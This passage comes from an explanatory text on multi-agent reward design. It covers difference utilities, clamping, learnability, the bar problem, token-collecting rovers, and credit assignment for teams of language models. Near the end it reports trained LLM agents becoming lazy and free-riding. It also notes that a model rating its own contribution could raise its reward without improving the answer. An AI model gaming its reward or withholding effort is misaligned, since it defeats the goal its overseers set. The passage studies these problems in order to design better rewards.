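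The bonus looks harmless because neither agent controls its own. But each controls the other's, and the factored condition ignores that effect.

A team game satisfies both conditions. Every agent's private utility is G, so the game is always factored, and a change that leaves no agent worse off can't lower G. The rovers satisfy neither condition, because a rover that switches to a duplicate picture lowers G without changing its own score.

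| System | Weakly trivial? | Factored? |
|---|---|---|
| Three agents with the equal split | Yes | No |
| Two agents with the bonus of 100 | No | Yes |
| Any team game | Yes | Yes |
| Rovers that score a point per picture | No | No |

### Guarantees and binding contracts

Wolpert and Tumer argue that weak triviality still helps when agents can guarantee themselves some level of utility. Suppose each agent has an action that secures this level whatever the others do, and is cautious enough to choose it. In a weakly trivial system G never falls as the private utilities rise, so a minimum for every agent also sets a minimum for G.

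How useful this is depends on the guarantees. Under the equal split, an agent on task A gets at least 3 whatever the other two do, while an agent on B is guaranteed only 1. Three cautious agents therefore choose A, and G is at least 9, close to its maximum of 10. In the road network, a driver's cost on either highway is at most 116, which is the cost if all six take the same one. The short cut can cost up to 136, so cautious drivers would avoid it. But the total cost is then only guaranteed not to exceed 696, which is much worse than the 552 of the bad equilibrium.

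In the most favourable case, each agent knows exactly what each of its actions will bring, because its utility doesn't depend on what the others do. An agent that raises its own utility then leaves everyone else's the same. Nobody is worse off, so weak triviality ensures that G doesn't fall.

Trade with binding contracts comes close to this case. Wolpert and Tumer describe a market of programs in which each agent's utility depends only on the goods it holds after a round of trading, and G rises with every agent's utility. Under a contract, each party can be sure that the whole exchange will take place. If the agents accept only trades that are certain to benefit them, G can't end up below its starting value.

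For example, one agent has a loaf worth 4 to it and 7 to a second agent. The second has a jar of honey worth 5 to it and 6 to the first. When they swap, the sum of their utilities rises from 9 to 13. If the loaf is worth 20 to a third agent with nothing to trade, giving it the loaf would raise the sum to 26, but the second agent, which now has the loaf, won't agree because it would lose 7. Contracts keep G from falling in this market, but they don't necessarily bring it near its maximum.

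The six drivers could also use a contract in which the two on the short cut agree to leave it together, which would reduce everyone's travel time by 9. The contract would have to bind all six, because once everyone's travel time is 83, any driver could again save 2 by taking the short cut. In the bar problem with one worthwhile night, no contract for a single week could help without making someone worse off. But over 28 weeks the 168 agents could take turns in groups of six. Each would attend once and receive about 2.6, far more than it would get from 28 crowded visits.

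Contracts have the opposite effect on the two agents with the bonus of 100. Once both agents are choosing a, neither will switch alone, because it would lose 10. But if they can make a binding agreement, they will switch to b together, and G will halve. A designer whose agents can make such agreements should therefore want the system to be weakly trivial as well as factored.

Some agents change their behaviour together even without contracts. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that language-model agents tended to cooperate rather than settle at a Nash equilibrium when their prompts covered several rounds and described a game in which one player's gain needn't be another's loss. One of the two games was Cournot competition, in which each firm decides how much to produce. These results depend on the prompts and the models, so a designer can't count on such cooperation.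 It may also be unwelcome, because firms in a Cournot game cooperate by producing less, which keeps prices high. All the firms gain, but G can fall if it also includes the buyers' interests.

### Coordinated systems

Wolpert and Tumer also considered a third condition, which still compares all agents at once but uses their intelligence instead of their private utilities. An agent's intelligence is the fraction of its possible actions that would have done no better than the one it took, given what the others were doing. They reasoned that it is reasonable to assume each well-designed agent will do nearly as well as it can in that situation, but not that all private utilities will be high, as the traffic example shows.

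A system is *coordinated* if, whenever every agent's intelligence is at least as high in one state as in another, G is also at least as high in the first. Weak triviality has the same definition, but with private utilities in place of intelligences.

The six drivers are not coordinated. When three use each highway, every driver would do better on the short cut and worse on the other highway, so each has an intelligence of 2/3. In the bad equilibrium, no driver can do better by switching, so every intelligence is 1, but the total cost is 552 instead of 498. Wolpert and Tumer make the same point with metering lights, which limit how fast cars can enter a freeway. If drivers behaved as though there were metering lights when there were none, each would give up a gain, but traffic as a whole would move better.

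In a coordinated system, every Nash equilibrium must have the highest G of any state, because each agent's intelligence is at its maximum of 1 there. A factored system can have equilibria with lower G. For example, if the two agents with actions a and b play a team game without the bonus, both choosing b is still an equilibrium, and G there is 5 instead of 10.

Even a factored system whose equilibria are all optimal may not be coordinated. Suppose the three agents with two tasks play a team game, so that they settle only where G is 10. When all three are on A, or all three are on B, each could raise G by moving, so each has an intelligence of 1/2. Coordination would require G to be the same in these two states, but it is 9 in one and 3 in the other.

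Wolpert and Tumer instead based their method on factoredness, which lets the designer set each agent's utility separately. Whether an agent's utility is factored depends only on that utility and G. Weak triviality and coordination depend on all the private utilities together, so changing one agent's utility may mean checking the whole set again.

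## Building utilities that meet the condition

A designer can make a system factored by giving each agent the system utility, G, minus a term that the agent's own action can't affect. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, call a private utility of this kind a *difference utility*:

g(x, r) = G(x, r) − D(r)

As before, x is the agent's own action and r stands for everyone else's. Utilities of this form make G an exact potential, so the system is factored. The designer builds each one in four steps:

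1. Write G as a formula or a program that turns any joint action into a number.
2. For each agent, choose a D that comes out the same whatever that agent does.
3. Subtract D from G and cancel the parts that appear in both.
4. Check that the agent, or the program that scores it, can obtain every number that remains. If not, go back to step 2 and choose another D.

In step 2, D must not depend on the agent's own action, so it can be the amount the others would produce without the agent. An easy mistake is to subtract the others' current shares from G instead, in order to credit the agent with whatever they don't receive. Those shares depend on what the agent does. In the three-agent example, with the other two on task A, the third agent would get 9 − 6 = 3 on A and 10 − 8 = 2 on B. These are its shares under the equal split, so it would still choose A.

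### The standard choices

The simplest choice of D is zero, which makes a *team game*. Most earlier work on learning agents with a common goal used this design. The designer doesn't have to work out anything about individual agents, but someone has to measure G for the whole system and send the value to every agent. In a large system, an agent can hardly detect its own effect on that value.

Another choice for D is the value G would have if the agent weren't there:

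g(x, r) = G(x, r) − G(r without the agent)

Wolpert and Tumer named this the *wonderful life utility*, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like if he had never been born. Later papers usually call it a difference reward. Researchers still use it, and *Cooperative Search and Track of Rogue Drones using Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it to train drones that hunt for other drones. The utility is also close to the Groves payments of mechanism design.

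Removal corrects the faults in several of the earlier examples. If two rovers photograph the same rock, each scores 0 for it, because the collection would still include the other's picture. Either rover therefore gains by going to a new rock. In the road network with three drivers on each highway, the first driver to take the short cut raises the total delay from 498 to 524. Without him, the other five would have a total delay of 393. His removal cost is therefore 105 on the highway and 131 on the short cut, so he stays on the highway.

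Some agents can't sensibly be absent. The designer can then replace the agent's action by some fixed action c, which Wolpert and Tumer call *clamping*:

g(x, r) = G(x, r) − G(c, r)

In *Reinforcement Learning in Distributed Domains*, Wolpert and Tumer checked this formula on the bar problem. They compared an agent's utility for two different nights and found that the terms involving the clamped action c cancel, so the difference in the agent's utility g equals the difference in the system's utility G, whichever nights the other agents attend and whatever c is. The clamped action doesn't have to be one the agent could take. An agent that can attend only one night can have its action clamped to attending all seven, or to a seventh of a visit on each.

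Instead of choosing one replacement, the designer can average over all the agent's actions:

g(x, r) = G(x, r) − Σ p(x′) G(x′, r)

The sum runs over every action x′ the agent could take, and p(x′) is the weight on that action. Wolpert and Tumer call this the *aristocrat utility*, because it measures how far an action is above or below the agent's own average.

The natural weights are the probabilities with which the agent currently takes each action, but these change once the agent starts to pursue its aristocrat utility. Suppose the third agent chooses A with probability p while the other two are on A. The average of G is then 10 − p, and the agent gets p − 1 on A and p on B. B is better by 1 whatever p is. But the agent's average score is 0 for every p, so if the weights were updated whenever p changed, changing p would never raise that average. The agent therefore has to compare its actions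 under one fixed set of weights.

The easiest remedy is to choose the weights in advance. Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, gave every action equal weight. They also simplified the calculation by evaluating G once, at the agent's average action, instead of averaging G over all the actions. This is equivalent to clamping the agent to a fictional action, such as one-seventh of a visit to each night. The simplified utility matches the aristocrat utility only if the average of G equals G at the average action, but both are factored.

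### The third agent's choice

If the other two agents choose A, G is 9 when the third agent chooses A and 10 when it chooses B. Without the third agent, G would be 8.

| Private utility | Subtracted term | On A | On B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | – | 3 | 2 |
| Team game | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Removal | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Clamping to A | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Clamping to B | 10 | −1 | 0 |
| Aristocrat, equal weights | 9.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

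Only the equal split gives A the higher score. All the others score B exactly 1 higher than A, which is how much better B is for the system. Negative scores do no harm, because an agent only compares the scores of its own actions.

Two agents on A and one on B is then an equilibrium, as it is for any factored utilities. If one of the agents on A were removed, G would be 6 + 2 = 8, so the removal utility gives that agent 10 − 8 = 2 if it stays and 9 − 8 = 1 if it moves to B. The agent on B also gets 2 if it stays and 1 if it moves.

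In the best state, each of the three agents scores 2 with removal, so the scores add up to 6, although the system produces 10. The difference is a problem if the designer must pay the scores out as money and the payments must add up to what the system produces, but not if software only learns from the scores.

In the bar problem, scoring agents by removal breaks up the even spread that the equal split produces. An agent on a night with 24 visitors scores −0.058, because the night would be worth 0.058 more without it. If it moved to another night as the 25th visitor, it would score −0.052, a gain of 0.006, and G would rise by the same amount. In the simulations of Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, agents with this utility reached the best attendance.

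### Where to clamp

Every fixed clamping action makes the system factored, but agents learn faster with some than with others. Wolpert and Tumer tested this on versions of the bar problem in which each agent attends between one and six nights a week. They compared clamping to no nights, which removes the agent, with clamping to all seven nights and to the average action. Clamping to the average action did well in every version, and removal was always somewhat worse. Clamping to all seven nights did badly when agents attended few nights, but did as well as the average action when they attended six.

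Attending six nights out of seven is close to attending all seven, so the two clamping actions are almost the same in that version. The results fit the rule that an agent should be clamped to an action close to its usual one. Subtracting G at a typical action removes more of the variation caused by the other agents.

The same rule may explain a result from Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari's simulation of 100 people who each use three of four music formats and want to share formats with their friends. They report that clamping each person to all four formats did over two orders of magnitude better than removing the person, so that they use no format. Removal is the more obvious baseline and resembles the economists' method. Clamping to all four may do better because someone who uses three formats is closer to using four than to using none.

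Removal also fails when G is undefined without the agent. In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert assign an agent to each of many measuring devices to decide whether that device is included. Each device has a fixed error, and the goal is to bring the average error of the included devices as close to zero as possible. If only one device is included, removing it leaves nothing to average. The designer then has to assign a value to the empty set or clamp the agent's action to including its device.

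### What each agent has to know

In many systems G is a sum of separate parts, such as the yields of two tasks or the values of seven nights, and each part depends only on how many agents take part in it. If an agent's utility is G minus the value G would have with that agent removed, every part the agent doesn't take part in cancels. The third agent on A gets 9 − 8 = 1, which it can work out from A's yields with and without it. If it were on B instead, it would get 2 − 0 = 2 and wouldn't need to know anything about A.

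With clamping to A, the agent on B needs the totals for both tasks to compute its utility. It adds 2 to B, and its absence takes 9 − 8 = 1 away from A, so its utility is 2 − 1 = 1. Wolpert and Tumer made the same comparison for the bar problem.

| Utility | Attendance figures an agent needs |
|---|---|
| Team game | All seven nights |
| Removal | The night it attended |
| Clamping to all seven nights | The six nights it did not attend |
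| Clamping to the average action | All seven nights |

Removal is often easier to compute than G. It requires the least information of the options in the table, but clamping to the average action gives better results, so a designer may have to choose between less communication and better performance.

Even when G isn't a sum of parts, a few totals may be enough for an agent to work out its effect on G. For example, the average error of the measuring devices depends on every included device. But an agent can calculate the average with and without its own device if it knows the sum of the included errors, the number of included devices and its own device's error.

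### One utility for a group

Some agents affect the system only together. Suppose two rovers carry one instrument between them, and neither can use it alone. Removing either rover loses everything the pair produces, and so does removing both. It makes sense to give them one shared utility:

g = G − G without the whole group

The subtracted term depends only on agents outside the group, so the utility is factored for each member. If several members change their actions together while everyone outside the group keeps the same actions, the shared utility still rises exactly when G rises, which separate utilities don't guarantee.

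When two of the three agents form a group, their shared utility is G minus the value of G without the group. If the third agent is on A, the subtracted term is 6, and the group gets 4 if its members split up and 3 if both are on A or both are on B. If the third agent is on B, the subtracted term is 2, and the group gets 8 if both members are on A, 7 if they split up and 1 if both are on B. In both cases, the group's utility is highest when G is 10.

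Agents within a group play a team game, so no member can easily tell its own effect from the others'. If the group includes every agent, the whole system plays a team game. Grouping therefore works best for small sets of agents that have the same effects.

### When G is unknown or costly to evaluate

An agent can observe G only for the joint action that took place, but D usually depends on G's value for one that didn't. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* that computing D requires either the complete formula for G or a simulator that the designer can reset and run again. Removal requires one extra evaluation of G per agent. The aristocrat utility requires one for each action available to the agent, but not for every combination of all agents' actions.

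A designer without the formula can estimate D, and an error in the estimate matters only if it varies with the agent's own action. Suppose the designer estimates that the other two agents on A would produce 5 without the third, when the true figure is 8. The third agent then gets 4 on A and 5 on B, and still prefers B. But if the estimate were 6 when the agent was on A and 8.5 when it was on B, the agent would get 3 on A and 1.5 on B, and would choose A. The safest arrangement is therefore to measure G itself, estimate only D, and keep the agent's actual action out of the estimate.

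Colby and Curran showed in 2015 that agents can use a local estimate of an unknown G in this way. In the two domains they tested, the agents learned faster and performed better than agents that received G. In *Surrogate Difference Evaluations with Limited Peer to Peer Communications*, King, Forer and colleagues used local information and messages between agents, and reported 95% performance with 0.04% of the communication volume.

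Castellini and colleagues instead trained one neural network for the whole system. It takes the system's state and the joint action, and learns to predict the reward that follows. For each agent, they averaged the network's predictions over that agent's possible actions and subtracted the average from the observed reward. The agents learned by a policy gradient method, which raises or lowers the probability of each action according to the reward it brings. Since an agent's probabilities always add up to 1, subtracting the same amount for every action doesn't change the average direction of learning. Castellini and colleagues proved that this holds even when the network's predictions are wrong. The agents need the network only during training.

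A better-known method, Counterfactual Multiagent Policy Gradients, estimates both terms. It learns to predict the long-run total reward, which is harder because the correct predictions keep changing as the agents learn. An error in its estimate of the first term can also mislead an agent, since that term depends on the agent's own action. Castellini and colleagues report that their approach can do significantly better than other policy gradient methods, particularly with more agents.

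A record of G's values alone isn't enough to estimate D. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) proves this with two agents that each output 0 or 1 at random. In one system, G is the first agent's output, and in another, it is the second agent's. G is 1 half the time in both systems, but the first agent affects it only in the first system. The designer also has to record what each agent did, or know how the system combines their actions.

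Sometimes nobody can write G down, but people can judge which of two stretches of behaviour is better. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (2026) describes a method that learns a separate reward for each agent from such judgements. The method assumes that improving any agent's reward doesn't reduce the system's return. This is only the one-way version of the factored condition, so a designer who uses the method should check that each learned reward also rises when the agent helps the system.

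In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of language models in which a Thinker writes out its reasoning and a Solver reads it and answers a mathematics problem. The Thinker's reward is the pair's score minus the Solver's score when it answers alone. The Solver produces its solo answer without seeing the Thinker's text, so the subtracted term can't depend on what the Thinker wrote. Removing the Solver would leave no answer to score, so its reward is instead a mixture of the team and solo results.

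The gains over a shared reward were small and uneven. With one training algorithm, accuracy on the MATH500 problem set rose by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points for all four models. On another set, AMC23, it rose by 10 points or more for three models and fell by 12.5 for the fourth. With a different algorithm, one model's MATH500 accuracy fell from 87.0% to 84.4%. The method also needed extra scoring, so the two designs didn't use the same amount of computing in these comparisons.

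*The Trace Is the State* (2026) notes that deleting an agent in such teams changes what every later agent reads, so the subtracted term reflects the value of the agent's presence, not of the message it sent. The term is the same for every message the agent could have sent at that point, so the ranking of those messages stays correct. But it differs from one decision to the next, so a designer shouldn't use these scores to compare the contributions of different agents or decisions.

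When a conversation is recorded as text, a designer can also replace a single message and rerun everything after it, instead of predicting what would have happened. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, found only one method among those it reviewed that estimates the effect of individual messages by replacing or removing them. That method requires more computation as the conversation gets longer and the number of messages increases.

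## Choosing a utility that agents can learn from

A team game and a difference utility have the same Nash equilibria. But an agent that learns by trial and error first has to find out which of its actions score well, and it gets only a single number after each try. How quickly it learns depends on how much of the variation in that number comes from its own actions.

Suppose each of a hundred groups of three agents has its own tasks A and B, with the same yields as before, and G is the total for all the groups. At first every agent picks a task at random, and choosing A rather than B raises G by 1.75 on average. In a team game the agent's score is G, and the total of the other 99 groups varies from round to round with a standard deviation of about 22. The agent would have to try each task about 1,200 times before the gap between its two average scores reached twice the standard error, a common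 threshold for telling a real difference from chance. If its score is instead G minus the value of G without it, the totals of the other 99 groups cancel out, and about six tries of each task are enough.

With only one group of three agents, the two figures would be about ten and six, so the team game's disadvantage comes mostly from the size of the system. Wolpert and Tumer compare the team game to paying employees in stock options. The options give everyone a reason to help the company, but they work better in a small company because employees of a large one can hardly see how their own work affects the share price.

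### Learnability

*Learnability* measures how strongly a private utility responds to the agent's own action compared with its response to everyone else's. At a joint action (x, r), where x is the agent's action and r stands for the others', it is

average of |g(x′, r) − g(x, r)| over x′, divided by average of |g(x, r′) − g(x, r)| over r′.

The numerator is the signal, the typical change in g when only the agent changes its action. The denominator is the noise, the typical change in g when the agent keeps its action and the others change theirs. Adding a constant to g or multiplying g by a constant does not change the ratio.

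When actions are continuous, Wolpert and Tumer also use a version for very small changes, which divides the size of g's gradient with respect to x by the size of its gradient with respect to r. Its value depends on the units of x, so it is useful only for comparing two utilities for the same agent at the same joint action.

Learnability is a guide to how well an agent will do, but it doesn't account for the specifics of the agent's learning program. In a later paper, Wolpert and Tumer used opacity, a ratio of noise to signal. They proved that an agent's average opacity sets an upper limit on its average intelligence, where intelligence is the fraction of its possible actions that would have done no better than the one it chose. Low opacity doesn't guarantee high intelligence, but they report that agents usually come close to the limit in practice.

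### How much a subtracted term helps

For a difference utility, g = G − D(r), the agent's own action changes g by exactly as much as it changes G. The signal is therefore the same as in a team game, and only the noise can differ. Dividing one learnability by the other gives

learnability of g ÷ learnability of G = ‖∂G/∂r‖ ÷ ‖∂G/∂r − ∂D/∂r‖.

Wolpert and Tumer prove this for the utility that clamps everything the agent affects. The ratio is large when D responds to the other agents in nearly the same way as G does, which is typical for a small agent in a large system. Their example is an ordinary resident of Peoria, Illinois, in the American economy. Somebody in Los Angeles has almost the same effect on gross domestic product with or without the person in Peoria, so almost all of that effect cancels.

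Clamping doesn't always make an agent's utility more learnable than G. Suppose G = xy, where x is the agent's state and y is the state of the others. Clamping the agent to a fixed value c gives g = xy − cy = (x − c)y. When y changes, G changes at the rate x and g at the rate x − c, so g is |x| ÷ |x − c| times as learnable as G. If x is 3, clamping to 2 triples the learnability, clamping to 0 leaves it unchanged, and clamping to −3 halves it. The ratio rises as c approaches x, so it helps to clamp an agent to a state close to its usual one.

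Wolpert and Tumer also argue that low learnability hurts an agent that has finished learning, because it still has to choose without knowing what the others will do. This is not a reason to prefer a difference utility to G. Subtracting a term from G speeds up learning, but it lowers the expected score of all the agent's actions by the same amount, so an agent that already knows its average scores makes the same choice under either utility.

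### When learnability and factoredness conflict

A utility is *perfectly learnable* if it depends only on the agent's own action, which leaves no noise. A system that is both perfectly learnable and factored would be convenient, but is often impossible.

When G = xy, no utility can be both factored and perfectly learnable. A perfectly learnable utility has the form ψ(x), which does not depend on y. If y is positive, raising x from 1 to 2 raises G, so a factored utility needs ψ(2) to be greater than ψ(1). If y is negative, the same change lowers G, so ψ(2) would have to be less than ψ(1). An agent that pursued ψ(x) anyway would lower G whenever y had the wrong sign, and Wolpert and Tumer call the system "anti-factored" in that case.

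The two properties are compatible only if G ranks an agent's actions in the same order whatever the other agents do. Farmers who each work a separate field would meet this condition if G is the total harvest. The three agents with two tasks don't, because an agent does better for G by choosing task A unless both of the others are already doing it.

A designer therefore usually has to compromise. Wolpert and Tumer advise giving factoredness more weight as the agents approach a Nash equilibrium, because a slightly wrong utility could then keep them in the wrong place. Far from equilibrium, a clear signal that is right most of the time may be more useful than an exact one that the agent can't detect.

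The alternative is to require factoredness and look for the most learnable utility that has it. The aristocrat utility takes G and subtracts the average of G over the agent's own actions. Under assumptions that Wolpert and Tumer describe as usually benign, it has the lowest expected opacity of all difference utilities.

### The bar experiment of 1999

Wolpert and colleagues first used the theory to route data packets, then tested it on the bar problem, with 168 agents each choosing one of seven nights every week. In one version all seven nights were equally valuable, and in the other only one night had any value.

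Each agent was a simple learner that kept an estimate of the reward it would receive on each of the seven nights. After each week, it moved its estimate for the night it had attended part of the way towards the reward it had just received. It then picked its next night at random, with better odds for nights with higher estimates, and this preference grew stronger as the weeks went on. The researchers compared the equal split, a team game based on the whole week's yield, and a difference utility based on removal. They used the same learning settings for all three and averaged the learning curves over 50 runs.

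| Reward | Weeks to converge, one valued night | Weeks to converge, seven equal nights | Average weekly yield in a typical case at week 2,000, seven equal nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | Never reached the best yield | Never reached the best yield | 3.25 |
| Team game | 1,250 | 6,500 | 6.01 |
| Difference utility | About 250 | Under 220 | 13.05 |

Wolpert and colleagues give the difference utility's times only by comparison with the team game, which took five times as long with one valued night and more than 30 times as long with seven. The highest possible yield with seven equal nights is about 13.24.

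Both factored rewards eventually led the agents to the best yield, but the equal split, which isn't factored, never did. The researchers estimated that with seven equal nights, the difference utility was about 11 times as learnable as the team reward. When they varied the number of agents in the version with one valued night, the team reward did well with few agents and worse with many, the difference utility's results hardly changed, and the equal split always did badly.

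The experiment used one kind of learner with one group of settings, so the factors of five and 30 are specific to that setup. A learner tuned for the team reward might have narrowed the gap but couldn't have removed its cause, since every agent's reward would still have included the effects of 167 other agents.

### Rovers collecting tokens

In the bar problem, each agent made a single choice per week. *Learning Sequences of Actions in Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, by Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert, studies agents that make a series of choices, as planetary rovers do. The rovers moved one square at a time over a grid and picked up tokens worth between 0 and 1. A token disappeared once a rover took it, and G was the total value collected in an episode. One experiment had 10 rovers on a 10 × 10 grid with 10 moves per episode, and another had 100 rovers on a 32 × 32 grid with 32 moves. The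 rovers trained for up to 1,000 episodes.

Rovers rewarded with the value of their own tokens did worse than rovers that moved at random, because they all went for the most valuable tokens. In the team game, performance also fell at first as the rovers learned the wrong actions, then slowly improved. Rovers with a difference utility came close to the best possible total on the small grid. The ranking was similar with 100 rovers, but the team game fell further behind.

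An example from the same paper shows how the selfish utility can reward a rover for lowering G. Two rovers have two moves each, and there are two tokens, worth 10 and 5. Rover 2 can reach the 10 in one move or the 5 in two. Rover 1 can reach only the 10, and needs both moves to do so. If rover 2 takes the 10, rover 1 finds nothing and G is 10. Rover 2 then scores 10 under the selfish utility but 0 under the difference utility, which is what the pair would lose without rover 2, because rover 1 would have picked up that token anyway. If rover 2 takes the 5, G is 15 and rover 2 scores 5 under either utility, so only the difference utility makes it choose the 5.

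The aristocrat utility should have been the most learnable, but it did no better than simple removal. Ten moves in four directions allow 4¹⁰, or about a million, sequences, far too many to average over. Tumer and colleagues therefore averaged only over the four directions of the latest move, weighting them equally. A utility that is best in theory can lose its advantage when the designer has to approximate it.

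### Counterfactual baselines

Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients (Foerster et al., 2018) applied the same idea to teams of neural networks. Its method, COMA, scores an agent's action by taking a network's prediction of the team's future reward and subtracting the average prediction over all the actions the agent could have taken, weighted by their current probabilities. This is an aristocrat utility with predictions in place of G. The average is the same whichever action the agent takes at that point, so the score is factored to the extent that the network's predictions are correct.

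Researchers in this field call the subtracted term a baseline and judge it by how much it reduces the random variation in each learning step. For example, suppose the other two agents are on A, so G is 9 if the third agent chooses A and 10 if it chooses B. The third agent currently picks each task half the time. One setting controls its probability of choosing B, and after each try a policy gradient method moves this setting up or down by half the agent's score.

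| Baseline | Push towards B after trying A | Push towards B after trying B | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (team game) | −4.5 | +5 | +0.25 |
| 8 (removal) | −0.5 | +1 | +0.25 |
| 9.5 (aristocrat, equal weights) | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

All three baselines push the agent in the right direction on average. But in the team game, each try mostly reinforces whatever the agent happened to do, and only a twentieth of the push is useful. With a baseline of 9.5, every try gives exactly the right push. The other agents never move in this example, so a baseline can help even when they aren't the source of the noise.

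Li and colleagues show that the best baseline is, in general, the average reward, with more weight on tries that would move the agent's settings further. They also prove that subtracting the team's result without the agent reduces the variation if that result is closer to the best baseline than zero is, measured by a weighted average of squared distances. As with learnability, the subtraction usually helps, but a poorly chosen term can do harm.

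### Language models that stop contributing

Teams of language models face the old difficulty in a new form. The team writes a long text and receives one score at the end, often just right or wrong, and the training program has to determine which messages contributed to that score.

*ReMA* is a framework in which one model plans how to think about a problem, another does the reasoning, and both learn from the team's result. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) reports that such training tends to produce lazy agents. It measures a step's influence by blocking later steps from using it and seeing how much the rest of the reasoning changes. After ReMA training, the reasoning model had substantially less influence than the planning model, a pattern the untrained pair did not show. Adding instructions against trivial answers raised the score by only 0.6 points, and the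 reasoning model's influence stayed below its level before training.

A shared reward is factored, so a model can never gain by withholding a contribution that would help the team. But it reinforces an empty message whenever the other model gets the answer right. These errors cancel out only over many tries, as in the bar problem. The pair may also have settled at a poor equilibrium, where the planning model already does all the work and the reasoning model can't improve the answer by changing on its own. A difference utility would speed up learning, but it has the same equilibria as the team game, so it couldn't remove a bad one. Details of the training algorithm could also favour short or empty messages under any reward.

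Li and colleagues designed their removal reward partly to discourage such free-riding. It gives an average reward of zero to a Thinker whose reasoning makes no difference to the Solver's results. To check whether trained Solvers used the Thinkers' messages, they removed those messages. Accuracy on the MATH500 problem set fell from 61.0% to 56.4% with one model, from 53.4% to 52.0% with another and from 77.6% to 76.0% with a third, so the Solvers used the messages, though not heavily.

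Their gains over a shared reward were small, perhaps partly because of the training algorithm. In the main comparison, they used one that scores each answer against the average of several answers to the same problem, so the shared reward already had a good baseline instead of zero. The new reward also subtracts the score of a separately generated solo answer from the score of each joint answer, so random variation in the solo score adds noise to the Thinker's reward. The AMC23 results are especially uncertain. Scores there move in steps of 2.5 points, as they would on a set of 40 problems, so a ten-point gain is four more right answers in a single run.

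Unlike the Thinker's credit, the Solver's reward isn't factored, because it mixes the pair's score with the Solver's solo score. If both scores are standardised and weighted equally, a change that raises the solo score by 2 units and lowers the pair's by 1 increases the Solver's reward even though the pair does worse.

Li and colleagues also tried having each model rate its own contribution and its partner's. The ratings shift the reward by at most 0.2, while a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one −1. This reward isn't factored either, because on a problem the pair gets right, a model can raise its reward by rating itself higher without improving the answer. The shift is too small to make a wrong answer earn more than a right one, but a model could still gain on average while the pair's accuracy falls. For example, a rating bonus of 0.05 on every right answer would outweigh a fall in accuracy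 from 100% to 98%. Compared with a shared reward, the ratings raised one model's MATH500 accuracy from 57.8% to 59.2% and left another's at 87.0%.

### Replaying a message

*C3*, the method in *The Trace Is the State*, replaces a recorded message with several alternatives and lets the rest of the team finish the task from each one. A message's credit is its average final score minus the average score of the alternatives. In a test with two agents and four continuations per alternative, C3's ranking of the messages had a correlation of 0.69 with the ranking from a reference that used 16 continuations. Two such references had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so there was little room for improvement. A network trained to predict the scores from the same data reached only 0.29.

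C3's credit is factored on average, because the scores of the alternatives don't depend on the message being judged. This holds only if the record contains everything that affects what happens next. If a model also consults a website that has changed since the first run, the replay no longer shows what the message would have led to.

A team of two agents trained with C3 beat one trained with MAGRPO, which gives every message in a run the same score, by 8.28 percentage points on MATH500 over five training runs. As in the bar experiment, both rewards are factored, and agents learned better from the one that isolates their own effect. The five runs also make this firmer evidence than the single runs of Li and colleagues.

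The noise in C3's credit depends on how many replays a message gets and how much the replays' final scores vary. With four alternatives and four continuations each, the variance of a message's credit is a third of the variance of a single final score. The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula for the credit's variance, whereas in a team game every extra agent can add noise. But more agents usually mean more messages to judge. If a team can run only eight replays per problem, five messages would leave fewer than two alternatives for each, which is too few to compare.

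*COSAC* (2026) tries to avoid scoring replays. It fits a model to runs the team has already completed, treating the reward as a sum of separate terms, and uses the model to estimate how an alternative action would have turned out, including its effect on agents that act later. The estimates are factored only where the sum ranks an agent's actions in the same order as the true reward. A reward like G = xy is hard to model this way because the value of each factor depends on the other.

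### Shapley credit

Several recent methods use the Shapley value, a formula for dividing a group's reward fairly. If agents join a team one by one, an agent's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the reward when it joins, averaged over all possible joining orders. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) uses it to credit language models after a success and lists three properties that make it fair: agents that contribute equally receive equal credit, an agent with no effect receives none, and the credits add up to the total. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies Shapley-based credit to teams in which one model plans and others carry out the work.

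A utility that gives each agent fair credit isn't necessarily factored. When all three agents are on task A, an agent that joins first adds 6, one that joins second adds 2 and one that joins third adds 1. Its Shapley value is the average, 3. If the same agent were alone on task B, it would add 2 in any order, so its Shapley value would also be 2. The equal split gives it the same amounts. An agent that pursues its Shapley value therefore joins the other two on A, and G falls from 10 to 9.

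This agrees with the equal split because agents on the same task are interchangeable, so they must receive equal credit, and the credits for a task must add up to its yield. A difference utility based on removal always credits an agent as if it were the last to join. It gives 1 on A and 2 on B, which is the right order for G, but the credits don't add up to the total.

With two agents, *Shapley-Coop* (2025) computes an agent's value as the average of what it achieves alone and what it adds to its partner. An agent can therefore receive more credit by getting better at working alone, even if it becomes a slightly worse partner. Like the Solver's mixed reward, this rewards something that isn't part of G, in this case solo performance. Shapley credit is factored when each agent adds a fixed amount regardless of what the others do, but then removal gives the same credit with far less computation.

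*Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) compares three ways of dividing a team's result among language models at each turn of a discussion: simple averaging, difference rewards and an approximate Shapley value. The credits determine what the team records as useful experience. With Shapley credit, the right answer came first in 35% of cases and among the top three in 49%. The paper reports that Shapley credit hurt both measures, although top-ten results were comparable. It attributes this to averaging over many possible teams, which dilutes the credit for a decisive step and rewards steady habits such as integrating colleagues' comments. The Shapley value also needs many more evaluations than the other methods and is noisy when only a few orders are sampled, so it can be hard to learn from as well as unfactored.

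## Accounting for effects that appear later

So far, G has mostly measured a single round, in which each action has its full effect immediately. In many systems, an action also changes what the agents can achieve later. The designer then wants a high total over time, which agents can lower by always doing what is best for the current round.

### Balancing the current load

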